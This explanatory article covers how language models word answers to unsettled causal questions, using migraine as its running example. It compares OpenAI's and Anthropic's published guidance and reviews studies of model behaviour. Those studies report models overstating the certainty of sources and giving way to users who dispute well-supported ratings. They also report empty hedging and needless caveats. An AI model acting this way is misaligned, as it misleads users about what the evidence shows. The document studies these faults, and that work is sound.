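# How language models can explain causes that science has not settled, without false precision or empty hedging

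## Unsettled causal questions and two ways of answering them badly

People ask many questions about causes of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They ask what causes depression, whether a food is harmful, or why only one of two sisters got a disease. Researchers often have only part of the answer.

"Why do I get migraines?" is one such question. Researchers know that migraine runs in families, that attacks in many women follow the menstrual cycle, and that taking painkillers on too many days a month can make headaches more frequent. They do not know why one person has attacks every week while a sibling has none, and they still argue about how an attack begins.

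Here are two invented replies to a question about what causes migraines. The first reads, "Migraines are 60% genetic, 25% stress and 15% diet. Stress lowers your serotonin, which makes the blood vessels in your head widen, and that causes the pain." The second reads, "Migraines are complex. Many factors can play a role, and they vary from person to person."

The first reply is falsely precise because it states numbers and a mechanism more exactly than the evidence allows. No study supports that three-way split. The blood-vessel explanation was standard for decades, but most researchers now think an attack starts in the nervous system and give the vessels a smaller, disputed part. Suppose the person asking takes painkillers four days a week. She reads "60% genetic", concludes that most of the problem is beyond her control, and puts her effort into giving up cheese. Nothing in the reply suggests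 that the painkillers might be contributing. She also can't tell that the percentages are guesses, because they look like percentages from a study.

The second reply contains no false statements, but it consists of empty hedges. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "probably", and it is empty when it would fit almost any question equally well. Every sentence in this reply would still be true if "back pain" or "insomnia" replaced "migraines". The reply gives the woman with the painkillers nothing she can use, and it obscures the fact that part of her question has an answer. If she hears only that everything is complex and varies, a supplement seller's theory looks as good as a neurologist's. This fault is the harder of the two to catch because checking for errors won't reveal it.

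Readers can learn from a hedge which claim is weak and why, as in "Stress probably sets off some attacks, but most of the evidence comes from patients' own diaries."

### Association, cause and risk

Suppose people with migraine have more attacks on days when they skip breakfast. That is an *association*, a statistical link between two things, whatever explains it. "Skipping breakfast brings on attacks" is a *causal claim*, which means that changing one thing would change the other. If it is true, the same people would have fewer attacks if they ate breakfast. The association can be real even if the causal claim is false. A bad night's sleep might make someone more likely both to skip breakfast and to have an attack. This would be *confounding*, in which a third factor affects both things and creates all or part of the link between them. Or the attack might start first, and its early nausea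 might take away the person's appetite.

Researchers have two main ways to sort these possibilities out. In a *cohort study*, they follow people over time and compare those who differ in some habit or exposure. They might follow 5,000 people with migraine and compare those who usually eat breakfast with those who don't. They can adjust for sleep if they recorded it, but not for anything they didn't record. In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign people to groups by chance. They might toss a coin for each of 400 people to decide whether that person eats breakfast every day or skips it. Poor sleepers then end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers, and so do people with traits that nobody measured. If the groups differ in attacks by more than chance would produce, breakfast is the likely reason. Many causal questions never get such a trial. Researchers can't assign people their genes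 or their childhoods, and no ethics committee would let them give people a suspected poison.

When a study finds an effect, there are two ways to describe its size. The *absolute risk* is the chance of the outcome, such as an attack on 2 of every 100 days with breakfast and 3 of every 100 without. The *relative risk* is the ratio of those chances, here 3/2, or 1.5. So "skipping breakfast raises your risk of an attack by 50%" and "skipping breakfast a hundred times causes about one extra attack" describe the same invented result. A reader who sees only the first will probably imagine a much bigger effect.

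### Certainty of evidence and model confidence

"Uncertain" can describe the evidence for a claim or a model's confidence in its answer. *Certainty of evidence* is how well the research in a field supports a claim, regardless of who is describing it. *Model confidence* is the probability a model gives, in words, in numbers or internally, that its own answer is right. Either can be high when the other is low.

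Many migraine patients report that chocolate sets off their attacks, but a craving for sweet food may itself be an early symptom of an attack, and the few small trials disagree. A model can be nearly certain that the question is open. "I'm not sure whether chocolate causes migraines" would be the wrong wording, because the reader will suppose that a better model, or a doctor, could settle it.

Familial hemiplegic migraine is a rare inherited form of migraine that temporarily weakens one side of the body. Geneticists have traced type 1 to mutations in the gene CACNA1A, and types 2 and 3 to other genes. A model that has learned this imperfectly might assign only a 60% probability to CACNA1A mutations causing type 1. If it then wrote that "the evidence on the gene is mixed", that would be false, because the uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's training and not from the genetic evidence.

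| | The model gives its answer a high probability | The model gives its answer a low probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Research has settled the question** | "Mutations in CACNA1A cause type 1." | "I think the gene is CACNA1A, but I may be mixing up the types. A genetics reference will have it." |
| **Research leaves the question open** | "Nobody has established whether chocolate sets off attacks. The trials are small and disagree." | "I don't know of a trial that settles this, but I may have missed one." |

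*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, about 70% of the claims to which a well-calibrated model gives a 70% probability should be true.

A good answer to a causal question needs to be calibrated, but it also needs resolution, meaning that the stated certainty differs between well-supported and poorly supported claims. A model that wrote only "Migraines are complex," with complete confidence, would be perfectly calibrated because the statement is always true, but it would be of no use to anyone. Calibration also can't be measured directly on the chocolate question, because that requires knowing which claims are true. The usual substitute is an outside rating of the evidence, such as one made with GRADE, the most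 widely used system for rating certainty of evidence.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how their models should behave, and each trains its models towards it. OpenAI often revises its document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. The notes mention no change to the sections on objectivity and on expressing uncertainty, but they also mention small edits without listing them. The wording discussed here comes from the version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), so anyone who trains or judges a model against the Spec should check it against the current text.

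On factual questions, OpenAI wants the model to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. Where there are several serious views, the model should present the best arguments for each and give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how good its evidence is. Where there is no valid opposing view, the model should answer plainly. One rejected reply to the question of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports begins by calling it a complex question with many differing perspectives.

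In its section on uncertainty, OpenAI asks the model to convey doubt whenever it would, or should, change what the user does, and to do so more explicitly as the doubt or the harm an error would do grows. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer.

Several of the worked examples apply to the two migraine replies. In one, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved reply gives the reasons suggested in reports, adds another possible reason, and notes that neither company has confirmed anything. One rejected reply states a single reason as fact. Another says only that it is hard to say and all speculation, which OpenAI also marks as a violation. A user who gets dizzy on standing up should be told that a sudden drop in blood pressure is the typical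 explanation, what its common causes are, and when to see a doctor. Replying "You have orthostatic hypotension", the medical name for that drop, is a violation. When the question is how many large animal species died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable answers, but "127" is not.

The most instructive example concerns the causes of the First World War. The rejected reply lists nationalism, militarism, imperial competition and alliances, and adds that all of them played significant roles. The approved reply has much the same list, but explains that rivalry fed the build-up of armies and that alliances turned a local dispute into a general war. OpenAI faults the rejected reply for ignoring the user's request for detail. The rejected reply also gives a multifactor explanation (an account in which several causes contribute, often by acting together) without explaining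 how the causes acted together.

The guidance doesn't fully cover unsettled science, though. OpenAI lists five sources of uncertainty: limits of the model's knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear user intent, questions that inherently have no definitive answer (such as those about private information), and predictions about the future. Questions that researchers could answer but haven't yet, like the one about chocolate, fit none of these well. The sample phrases for a leading guess, "I think", "I believe" and "It might be", mostly express how confident the model is, so a writer who used them for the chocolate question would make the mistake described above.

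Trainers need to apply the ranking carefully for the same reason. If nobody knows what causes something, "nobody knows" is the confident right answer and belongs at the top. A trainer who penalized every hedge would also remove the hedges that accurately state what is unknown.

The rule on numbers also allows unsupported figures. By default, OpenAI does not want the model to put percentages on its own uncertainty, but "60% genetic" is a claim about migraine, not about the model's answer. It falls under the advice to round uncertain quantities and use words like "about". The model could follow that advice by writing "about 60% genetic", and the figure would have no more support than before.

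Anthropic, the developer of Claude, treats calibration as part of honesty. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to hold calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, and to avoid conveying a belief with more or less confidence than it has, so underclaiming is as much a fault as overclaiming. It calls deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate people, "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty norms. It also rejects help that hedges everything, poor answers to medical questions that come from excessive caution, and caveats that lengthen a reply without improving it. Where empirical consensus is lacking, it asks Claude to try to represent several perspectives.

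Whether a vague answer is cowardly depends on why the model gave it. If a model writes "it's complex" out of habit, when there is no controversy to avoid, only the complaints about caution and caveats apply. The migraine reply is probably an example of this.

The two companies differ on what the model's certainty should be based on. OpenAI gives weight to how widely people accept a view, alongside the evidence for it. Askell and colleagues want the model's certainty to match the evidence, even where that conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. The difference hardly matters for migraine, but it matters a good deal when a health agency's position goes further than its evidence or lags behind it. A model that is free to disagree with official bodies can also be wrong when they are right.

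Both documents describe aims. OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, and Askell and colleagues make a similar admission about Claude. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a north star and present tests of how closely models follow it. OpenAI has also been working on both faults at once. In March 2026, it announced that its GPT-5.3 Instant model would produce fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing".

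### The caveat about test scores

One approved answer in the Model Spec's section on fairness resembles the second migraine reply. A user asks for average scores on the SAT, a US university admissions test, by ethnicity and by parents' education. The reply gives the figures with a citation. For example, students whose parents have no high school diploma average 903, and those whose parents have one average 961. The reply then notes that the gaps "are influenced by a complex interplay of underlying factors" and names two, the quality of education available to students and their socioeconomic status.

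Without the two named factors, that sentence would fit a difference in height, income or lifespan between any two groups, so the factors are the only information in it. The reader does not learn how much of a gap they explain or how anyone found out. The vague half of the note sounds cautious, but the specific half makes a causal claim ("are influenced by") with no hedge and no source of its own, beneath figures that show only associations. For the second set of figures, the explanation is also partly circular, because socioeconomic status defines the groups and researchers commonly count parents' education as part of it.

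In fairness to OpenAI, the user asked for a breakdown, not for reasons, and the example is meant to show that a model should discuss group differences. The only rejected reply is a refusal to give the figures. The note is presumably meant to keep readers from concluding that ethnicity itself produces the scores, which is sensible. A plainer note that included possible confounders and a way to test them would do this better: "These are group averages, and they do not show why the groups differ. The groups may also differ in family income and schooling. To see how much those matter, researchers have to compare students who are alike in both." If the user then asked why the gaps exist, the model would have to report what such comparisons have found instead of citing "a complex interplay."

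## How current models misstate the strength of causal evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic want their models' wording to match the evidence, but in tests published in 2025 and 2026, it often didn't. The models overclaimed more often than they underclaimed, with notable exceptions, and the size of the problem depended a lot on what the user asked for.

### Rewriting a source

When someone asks a model about a cause, it often answers by restating a text, such as a web page or the abstract of a paper. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested whether models preserve the original's level of certainty when they do this. In one example, a chest X-ray report offers chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as one possible explanation for extra space behind the patient's breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small model, left out the hedge when it paraphrased the report and presented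 the disease as the cause.

The researchers gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the scientific ones as if for The New York Times and the radiology ones in simple language for patients.

Earlier automatic measures scored each text on its own and rated nearly everything as highly certain, so they missed small shifts. Belem and colleagues instead had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the original with the rewrite without knowing which was which. It chose on a five-point scale which text stated the main finding with more certainty. It judged every pair twice, once in each order, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts pointed in opposite directions. The distortion rate is the share of rewrites with any shift in certainty, slight or clear. It measures faithfulness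 to the source, not to the evidence, so a model that copies an overclaim gets a perfect score.

The researchers checked the judge, GPT-5.4 mini, by asking 129 people to compare 240 of the pairs. The people agreed with each other only weakly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The judge's verdicts correlated with the average human verdict at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The judge is therefore at least as good as one more person at predicting the average reader's verdict. But when readers disagree this much about which of two sentences is more certain, the rates are better for comparing models and tasks than for counting clear errors.

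When the models paraphrased the scientific sentences, the certainty shifted in 37.5% to 64% of them. In the news versions, the rate reached 75%. The rate was lower for radiology, at 12.5% to 38.3%. The same judge found shifts in 23.9% of human-written news texts about the same kind of findings, although those writers did not have the same instructions as the models.

Most of the models strengthened claims 1.5 to 2 times as often as they weakened them. Some of that difference could arise because hedged sentences have more room to become firmer than firm ones do, so Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty sources. Four of the five models strengthened 50% to 75% of the least certain scientific sentences, but models weakened only 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. However, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B strengthened and weakened scientific claims about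 equally often, and Llama weakened radiology claims more often than it strengthened them.

The researchers then ran larger models from three companies on two of the tasks. This table shows the share of rewrites that the judge rated as stronger or weaker than the source. Each "weaker" figure is the total share of shifted rewrites minus the share rated stronger.

| Model | News, stronger | News, weaker | Radiology paraphrase, stronger | Radiology paraphrase, weaker |
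|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23% | 21% | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15% | 24% | 10% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% | 20% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49% | 27% | 15% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

In the news task, the larger Claude models strengthened fewer claims, while the larger Gemini model did no better than the smaller one. GPT-5.4 weakened twice as many news claims as it strengthened, yet in radiology it strengthened far more than it weakened. Language models overclaim on average, but the average describes some models poorly, so anyone who deploys a model has to test it on the task it will do.

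Overclaims can also build up when a model repeatedly rewrites a claim. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase a sentence and then its own output, for up to five passes. Most of the shift in scientific sentences came in the first pass, but the share of strengthened claims kept rising for radiology sentences, from 20% after one pass to 40% after five for Claude Haiku 4.5. The share of weakened claims hardly moved. The radiology reports contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per hundred words, which may have left more hedges to lose in later passes, though the researchers do not treat this explanation as established. The same repetition can easily happen by accident, for example when one program summarises a paper, a website summarises the summary, and a chatbot answers from the website.

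Belem and colleagues reduced the distortion, but did not eliminate it, by telling the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the certainty of the original. The average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Strengthening and weakening became about equally common, so a developer who looked only at the average change in strength would miss that about four in ten rewrites still had the wrong strength.

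All of these figures are for single sentences. In whole abstracts, the models changed the strength of 15% to 25% of the claims, and strengthened them 3 to 11 times as often as they weakened them. Nobody has yet checked the whole-abstract measure against human readers in the same way.

### The earlier finding on summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, had already found a related fault in older models. They had ten models summarise abstracts and articles from journals such as *Nature* and *The Lancet*, and checked the 4,900 summaries for generalised conclusions. A conclusion counted as generalised if it described a whole category of people or things instead of the group studied, used the present tense, or recommended an action. The odds of containing such a conclusion were about twice as high for the summaries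 as for the original abstracts.

Some models generalised much more often than the abstracts they summarised. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries and 89 of Llama 3.3 70B's. For full articles, the models' odds of generalising were nearly five times those of experts who write short summaries for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*.

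In one example from the study, the original abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with an incrementally lower risk of type 2 diabetes". In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change from past to present tense. It also turns an association into a causal claim, which is more serious, and none of their three categories covers that change.

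The main objection to the study is that many generic statements are legitimate. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is generic, in the present tense, and correct. Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, points out that abstracts are among the most cautiously worded parts of a paper, that scientists generalise much further in their discussion sections, and that people read summaries partly to learn what a result means for them. Peters and Chin-Yee accept some of this, noting that generic statements can make science easier to follow and that they did not judge whether the broader claims were warranted.

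The objection works well against the count of tense changes, but less well against the worst examples. In one trial, two doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, without mentioning the dose or duration. Even a reader who expects summaries to be loose could not recover the trial's limits from that. The study therefore shows that the models dropped limits, but it does not show how often this misled anyone.

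The two rewriting studies also disagree, which makes it hard to draw practical advice from them together. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer generalised conclusions when they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to zero. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at that setting. Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, whereas the instructions Belem and colleagues used helped. Peters and Chin-Yee measured scope, Belem and colleagues measured certainty, and the two teams tested different models.

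Results for Claude also differ between studies. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between Claude's summaries and the original abstracts, and recommend Claude for this work. But 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 100 summaries contained a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of the abstracts, and the researchers could not rule out chance. In the later news task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the two highest distortion rates. Grawitch reports that newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude did not reliably repeat the errors, but that test used a single article, so it is weak evidence.

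### Giving advice

In a rewriting task, the source already contains the hedge. But a user asking for advice may supply only a correlation, and the model then has to notice what evidence is missing. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) tested whether models do. Okumura uses *causal caution* to mean withholding a causal judgment when the evidence cannot support one, and explaining why.

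The test used six business scenarios, each containing a correlation that could not establish a cause. In one, companies that had adopted generative AI had cut their labour costs by 15% on average, but they might also have differed from other companies in size and industry. Each scenario had an academic version, in which the user asked the model to examine the data academically and logically, from the perspective of causal relationships, and a practical version, in which the user asked what management should do and wanted an answer to present at a meeting. Four models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) answered each version of each scenario ten times, which gave 480 replies.

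Claude Opus 4.7 then scored the replies from 0 to 3. A reply that treated the correlation as causal got 0. One with only a superficial reservation, such as "please consider carefully", got 1. A reply passed if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific problem such as confounding or reverse causation. Depending on the model, 91.7% to 100% of replies passed in the academic version, and 6.7% to 18.3% in the practical one.

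Most of the failing replies from the Claude models seem to have contained empty hedges. The average scores Okumura reports imply that at least 32 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 50 failing replies scored 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed in a different way, since at least 36 of its 56 failing replies must have scored 0. A scorer who only counted cautious phrases would have credited the Claude replies for reservations that told the manager nothing.

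Nearly all the practical replies that passed came from one scenario, in which the user asked, "How should we judge this?" In the other five, the user wanted help with a proposal, a plan or an explanation, and only 1 of 200 replies passed. Okumura noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so it needs a new test with more scenarios of each kind. If that test finds the same pattern, the way a user asks the question matters more than whether the setting is practical.

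The models could produce the missing caution when prompted. Okumura followed each practical reply with the message "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." The share of replies that passed rose to 73.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 93.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 98.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 100% for GPT 5.5.

The contrast between academic and practical framing is less clean than it looks from the numbers, because the academic prompt and the follow-up message both explicitly asked for causal scrutiny. Okumura has shown that these models question a causal claim when asked to, but almost never when asked for help acting on it. That is still a serious fault, because the managers who most need a warning about confounding are the ones who don't know to ask about it.

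The scenarios all concerned business, the prompts were in Japanese, and the model that scored the replies was also one of the four under test. Okumura checked 50 of the scores by hand, all for a single model, and agreed with 90% of them. A woman who asks "What should I stop eating to get rid of my migraines?" is making much the same kind of request as the managers did, but models may hedge more readily on medical questions, and the experiment included none.

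### Judging the evidence itself

A model might word its answers badly and still be a good judge of evidence. Three studies tested the judgment more directly.

Cochrane is a non-profit that publishes systematic reviews, in which experts collect the studies on a medical question and weigh them together. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues turned the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions for *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025). They gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion and asked whether the treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, whether its effect was uncertain, or whether there was not enough data. DeepSeek V3 did best, with 62.4% correct, and GPT-4.1 got 60.4%.

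The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", where they often chose a plausible but definite answer instead. They also agreed with the reviewers more often when the reviewers had rated the evidence higher on GRADE. They therefore erred most often when readers most need a warning that the evidence is weak. The pattern remained when a longer prompt asked the models to summarise each study's design and population and to grade its evidence.

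Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scientific scepticism. Their results fit that conclusion, but one of their supporting comparisons is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study agreed with the reviewers' conclusion, and 41% when none did. But the researchers used DeepSeek V3 to decide whether each study agreed. If it misread a question's studies one at a time, the question was put in the second group, and the model would probably also misread those studies when answering the question. The models also had only the abstract for about two-thirds of the studies, and an abstract can leave out the flaws that made the reviewers doubtful.

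A second study, *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (Tayebi Arasteh, 2026), tested 22 open-weight models on short medical claims. Each model rated the evidence for each claim as high, moderate, low or very low, without seeing any studies. The typical model chose the right grade 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing, and its grades had almost no relation to the reference grades.

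Tayebi Arasteh then tested whether a simple statistical estimator could learn to predict a claim's grade from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads the claim. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the estimator scored 71.8 at telling the grades apart for the typical model. This score does not show that the models represent the strength of the evidence, because the estimator had mostly learned which vocabulary goes with which grade. A program that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim scored 78.9, and adding the activations lowered its score. When the estimator learned from two grading systems and then had to predict grades from a third, its score fell to 52.

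The poor result for stated grades needs careful interpretation because neither a model nor a doctor could reliably infer most of the grades from a one-sentence claim. About 96% of the graded claims reported the finding of a single trial, and the grade came from ranking that trial's risk of bias against other trials in the same collection. The accuracy figures are also misleading because nearly half of the test claims were in the "low" category. A program that always answered "low" would have been right 48.5% of the time, slightly better than the typical estimator's 47%. The study is a good reason not to trust a grade that a small open model attaches to a bare claim, but it does not show whether a leading model can recall how experts have graded a well-known question, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer.

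The third study tested newer models and found an error in the opposite direction. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used data from drug experiments on cancer cells, gene-editing experiments and studies that link genetic variants to human traits. For example, they might give a model the hypothesis that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene, along with up to 16 results from related experiments, and ask for the probability that a direct test supports the hypothesis.

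Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were fairly good at telling which hypotheses the direct test supported. They gave a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one about three times out of four. But they were poorly calibrated. Their probabilities were too low overall, and as a result their forecasts were not significantly better than answering 50% every time.

The test's design may partly explain the low probabilities. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half were supported, but a scientist who tried drug and gene combinations at random would expect a much lower share. When the researchers told the models to start from 50%, their calibration improved modestly, but they became worse at telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones.

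The models also overreacted to individual results. Qwen3 30B overreacted most when it answered without reasoning first. If one result moved its estimate from 50% to 91%, that result would, on average, have justified an estimate of only about 57%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol also overreacted, but less. If models treat health research the same way, which Igoe and colleagues did not test, a single new trial of chocolate and migraine could change an answer far more than it should.

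### Answering a user who disagrees

A model can also start with a reasonable rating and drop it when the user objects. Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*. They used 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a government report in which experts rate their confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low, and asked 19 small open models to give each claim's rating. In some versions of the question, the user stated a wrong rating as a personal belief, challenged the right one, or said that researchers disagreed with it.

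Mistral 7B matched the experts 52.9% of the time when the prompt contained only the claim and the question, but only 4.3% of the time when the user also cited unnamed researchers who disagreed. Citing the researchers hardly affected Llama 3.1 8B, but its agreement with the experts fell from 31.8% to 14.7% when the user asked whether it was sure. A developer who tested only one kind of objection could easily miss the one that affects a particular model.

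The first of those figures is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always answered "high" would match the experts on 54% of the claims. The drop is real, but it is only partly a failure to stand by the evidence. The objections that Koneru and colleagues print as examples all end with "Please rate it accordingly", so a model that changed its rating was also following an instruction. For about three-quarters of the claims, the experts' rating was high or very high and the user pushed for "low". The models therefore mostly understated the evidence under pressure, which is what someone trying to cast doubt on a settled cause would want.

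For people who write answers, the most relevant finding is that listing research gaps can make a model match experts less often. For each claim, the climate report gives the evidence, the research gaps and the experts' explanation of their confidence, in that order. Koneru and colleagues added these parts one at a time. With the claim alone, Gemma 3 12B matched the experts in 26.9% of cases when the user cited disagreeing researchers. That fell to 16.6% when the evidence was added and to 11.7% when the gaps were added, then rose to 47.3% when the experts' explanation was included too. Llama 3.1 8B followed the same pattern, but Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did much better once they had the evidence, and the list of gaps made little difference to them.

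The last step is unsurprising because the explanation usually names the confidence level. The drop before it shows that a list of unknowns with no overall verdict made it easier for a user to talk at least some models out of a well-supported claim. Human readers may not behave like Gemma 3 12B, but it seems wise to state a claim's overall certainty alongside the gaps in its evidence.

### Why models might do this

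Belem and colleagues asked models about each scientific claim separately and found no meaningful correlation between a model's answer and how it changed the claim's certainty. This counts against the simplest explanation, that a model strengthens the claims to which it already gives a high probability.

Another possibility is that models imitate the texts in their training data. Science journalists often drop hedges, and published papers sometimes describe an association as a cause. The higher distortion rates in the news task fit this explanation. But the same judge found shifts in only 24% of the human news texts, against 44% to 75% of the models' versions, so imitating ordinary journalism would not fully explain the models' rates. The models may have learned an exaggerated version of the style, or something else may also be raising the rates.

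Preference training is another possible cause. Developers collect people's ratings of different replies and train the model to produce the kind that people rate highly. If raters like confident answers, the model will learn to give them. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work in which models began to favour expressions of certainty after this training, and in which raters penalised expressions of doubt. But that work tested question answering, not rewriting, and none of the studies in this section compared the same model before and after preference training. The low probabilities from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are also evidence against the idea that training makes models more confident about everything. It may affect their prose more than the probabilities they give.

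The best-supported explanation is that the type of request makes the answer sound more certain. Researchers tested this by changing what the user asked for while keeping the underlying facts the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the certainty of 48% of scientific sentences when it paraphrased them and 75% when it rewrote the same sentences as news. Okumura's models received the same business data with both versions of the request. These comparisons support a causal claim about the request, while the evidence on training data and preference training is still mostly correlational.

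However, they do not explain why a request has this effect. Okumura suggests that preference training teaches models to put helpfulness first when a user wants a plan. If so, the request's effect would itself be a result of preference training. That is plausible, but testing it would require running the same scenarios on one model at several stages of its training.

### Which models remain untested

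None of these studies tested a model from Anthropic's Claude Fable line, OpenAI's GPT-6 line or Google's Gemini 4 line. The newest models in any of them, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, were tested only on laboratory and genetic data. The newest models tested on advice were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the newest tested on rewriting were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The comparison with Cochrane reviews included no models released after 2025, and the studies of evidence grades and user pressure included no closed models.

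We can't assume that newer models do better, though they may well. Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the newer models in their study generalised more than the older ones. In the rewriting study, larger models improved in one family but not in another. Belem and colleagues have published their data and code, so a developer can run the rewriting test on a new model. Okumura's follow-up message is even easier to try, and a health version would fill the most important gap.

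## Splitting a causal question and finding which parts are open

A writer can hedge the right part of an answer only after working out which part is uncertain. That takes three steps: checking whether researchers regard the question as open, splitting it into separate claims, and finding out why each uncertain claim is uncertain.

### Open questions and public disputes

People still argue about some questions that researchers have settled, such as whether vaccines cause autism. A model that gives each side equal weight creates *false balance*, making the two positions look equally well supported when the evidence strongly favours one.

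Reporting how many experts take each side of an issue doesn't necessarily fix this. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave readers these counts and also showed some of them comments from two experts who disagreed. On uncontroversial issues, the readers who saw the comments were about one-third less likely than the others to believe that the experts agreed, as Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports.

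In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, found that contrarian views lowered readers' estimates of expert agreement even when the consensus view appeared beside them. The estimates did not drop among readers who then saw a statement about the weight of the evidence. The experiments covered only one topic, but they suggest that an answer to a settled question should state in plain words where the evidence points, after any opposing claim it has to mention.

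A writer can tell the two kinds of question apart by looking at where the disagreement occurs. If recent systematic reviews reach the same conclusion and the objections come mostly from outside the field, the question is only publicly disputed. If the reviews contradict each other, or specialists write that they don't know, it is open. Surveys of experts are also useful, but they record opinions, so it helps to check the evidence behind them. The number of web pages on each side is a poor guide.

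### Five claims in one question

For any factor that might cause a disease, "What causes it?" contains at least five claims:

1. The factor makes the disease more frequent in some people.
2. It does so by a certain amount, in certain people.
3. It works through a certain mechanism.
4. It accounts for a certain share of all cases.
5. It caused this person's case.

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), a lecture to doctors, the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued that the decisive question for prevention is whether changing a factor would change how often a disease occurs. How the factor does so is a separate question, which may take much more research to answer.

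One of Hill's examples was a nickel refinery in South Wales with about 1,000 workers and pensioners. Between 1929 and 1938, 16 of them died of lung cancer, when national death rates predicted one. Another 11 died of cancer of the nasal sinuses, when the rates predicted a fraction of one. All the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. Nobody had identified the substance responsible, but Hill had no doubt that the refinery was a grave hazard.

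The first claim was therefore close to certain, while nothing was known about the third. On the second, lung cancer deaths were 16 times the expected number among men who had started work at the refinery before it changed its methods in 1923, and later recruits had no excess. On the fourth, the refinery could have caused only a tiny share of Britain's lung cancers. The fifth claim was unusually strong, because about 15 of the 16 deaths would not have happened at national rates.

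The fifth claim is usually much weaker. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* (Höfler, 2005) explains that a factor's effect on one person is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers usually estimate average effects across a population. If a factor doubles a risk, about half of the exposed people who fall ill would have fallen ill anyway, and usually nobody can tell which half.

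The size of an effect can also vary between populations, because most causes act together with others. The tuberculosis bacterium, for example, is necessary for the disease but not sufficient. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* (Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues, 2020) gives an invented example in which overcrowding multiplies the risk of active tuberculosis by 3.5 in one population and by 2 in another, because unmeasured factors differ between them. Quoting either figure without naming the population would be falsely precise.

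Confusing whether a cause has an effect with how it produces that effect leads to two opposite errors. Someone who wants to cast doubt on a cause can point to its unknown mechanism as if that showed the effect itself was unknown. A model can state a speculative mechanism as firmly as the well-supported link it is meant to explain.

### Why a claim is open

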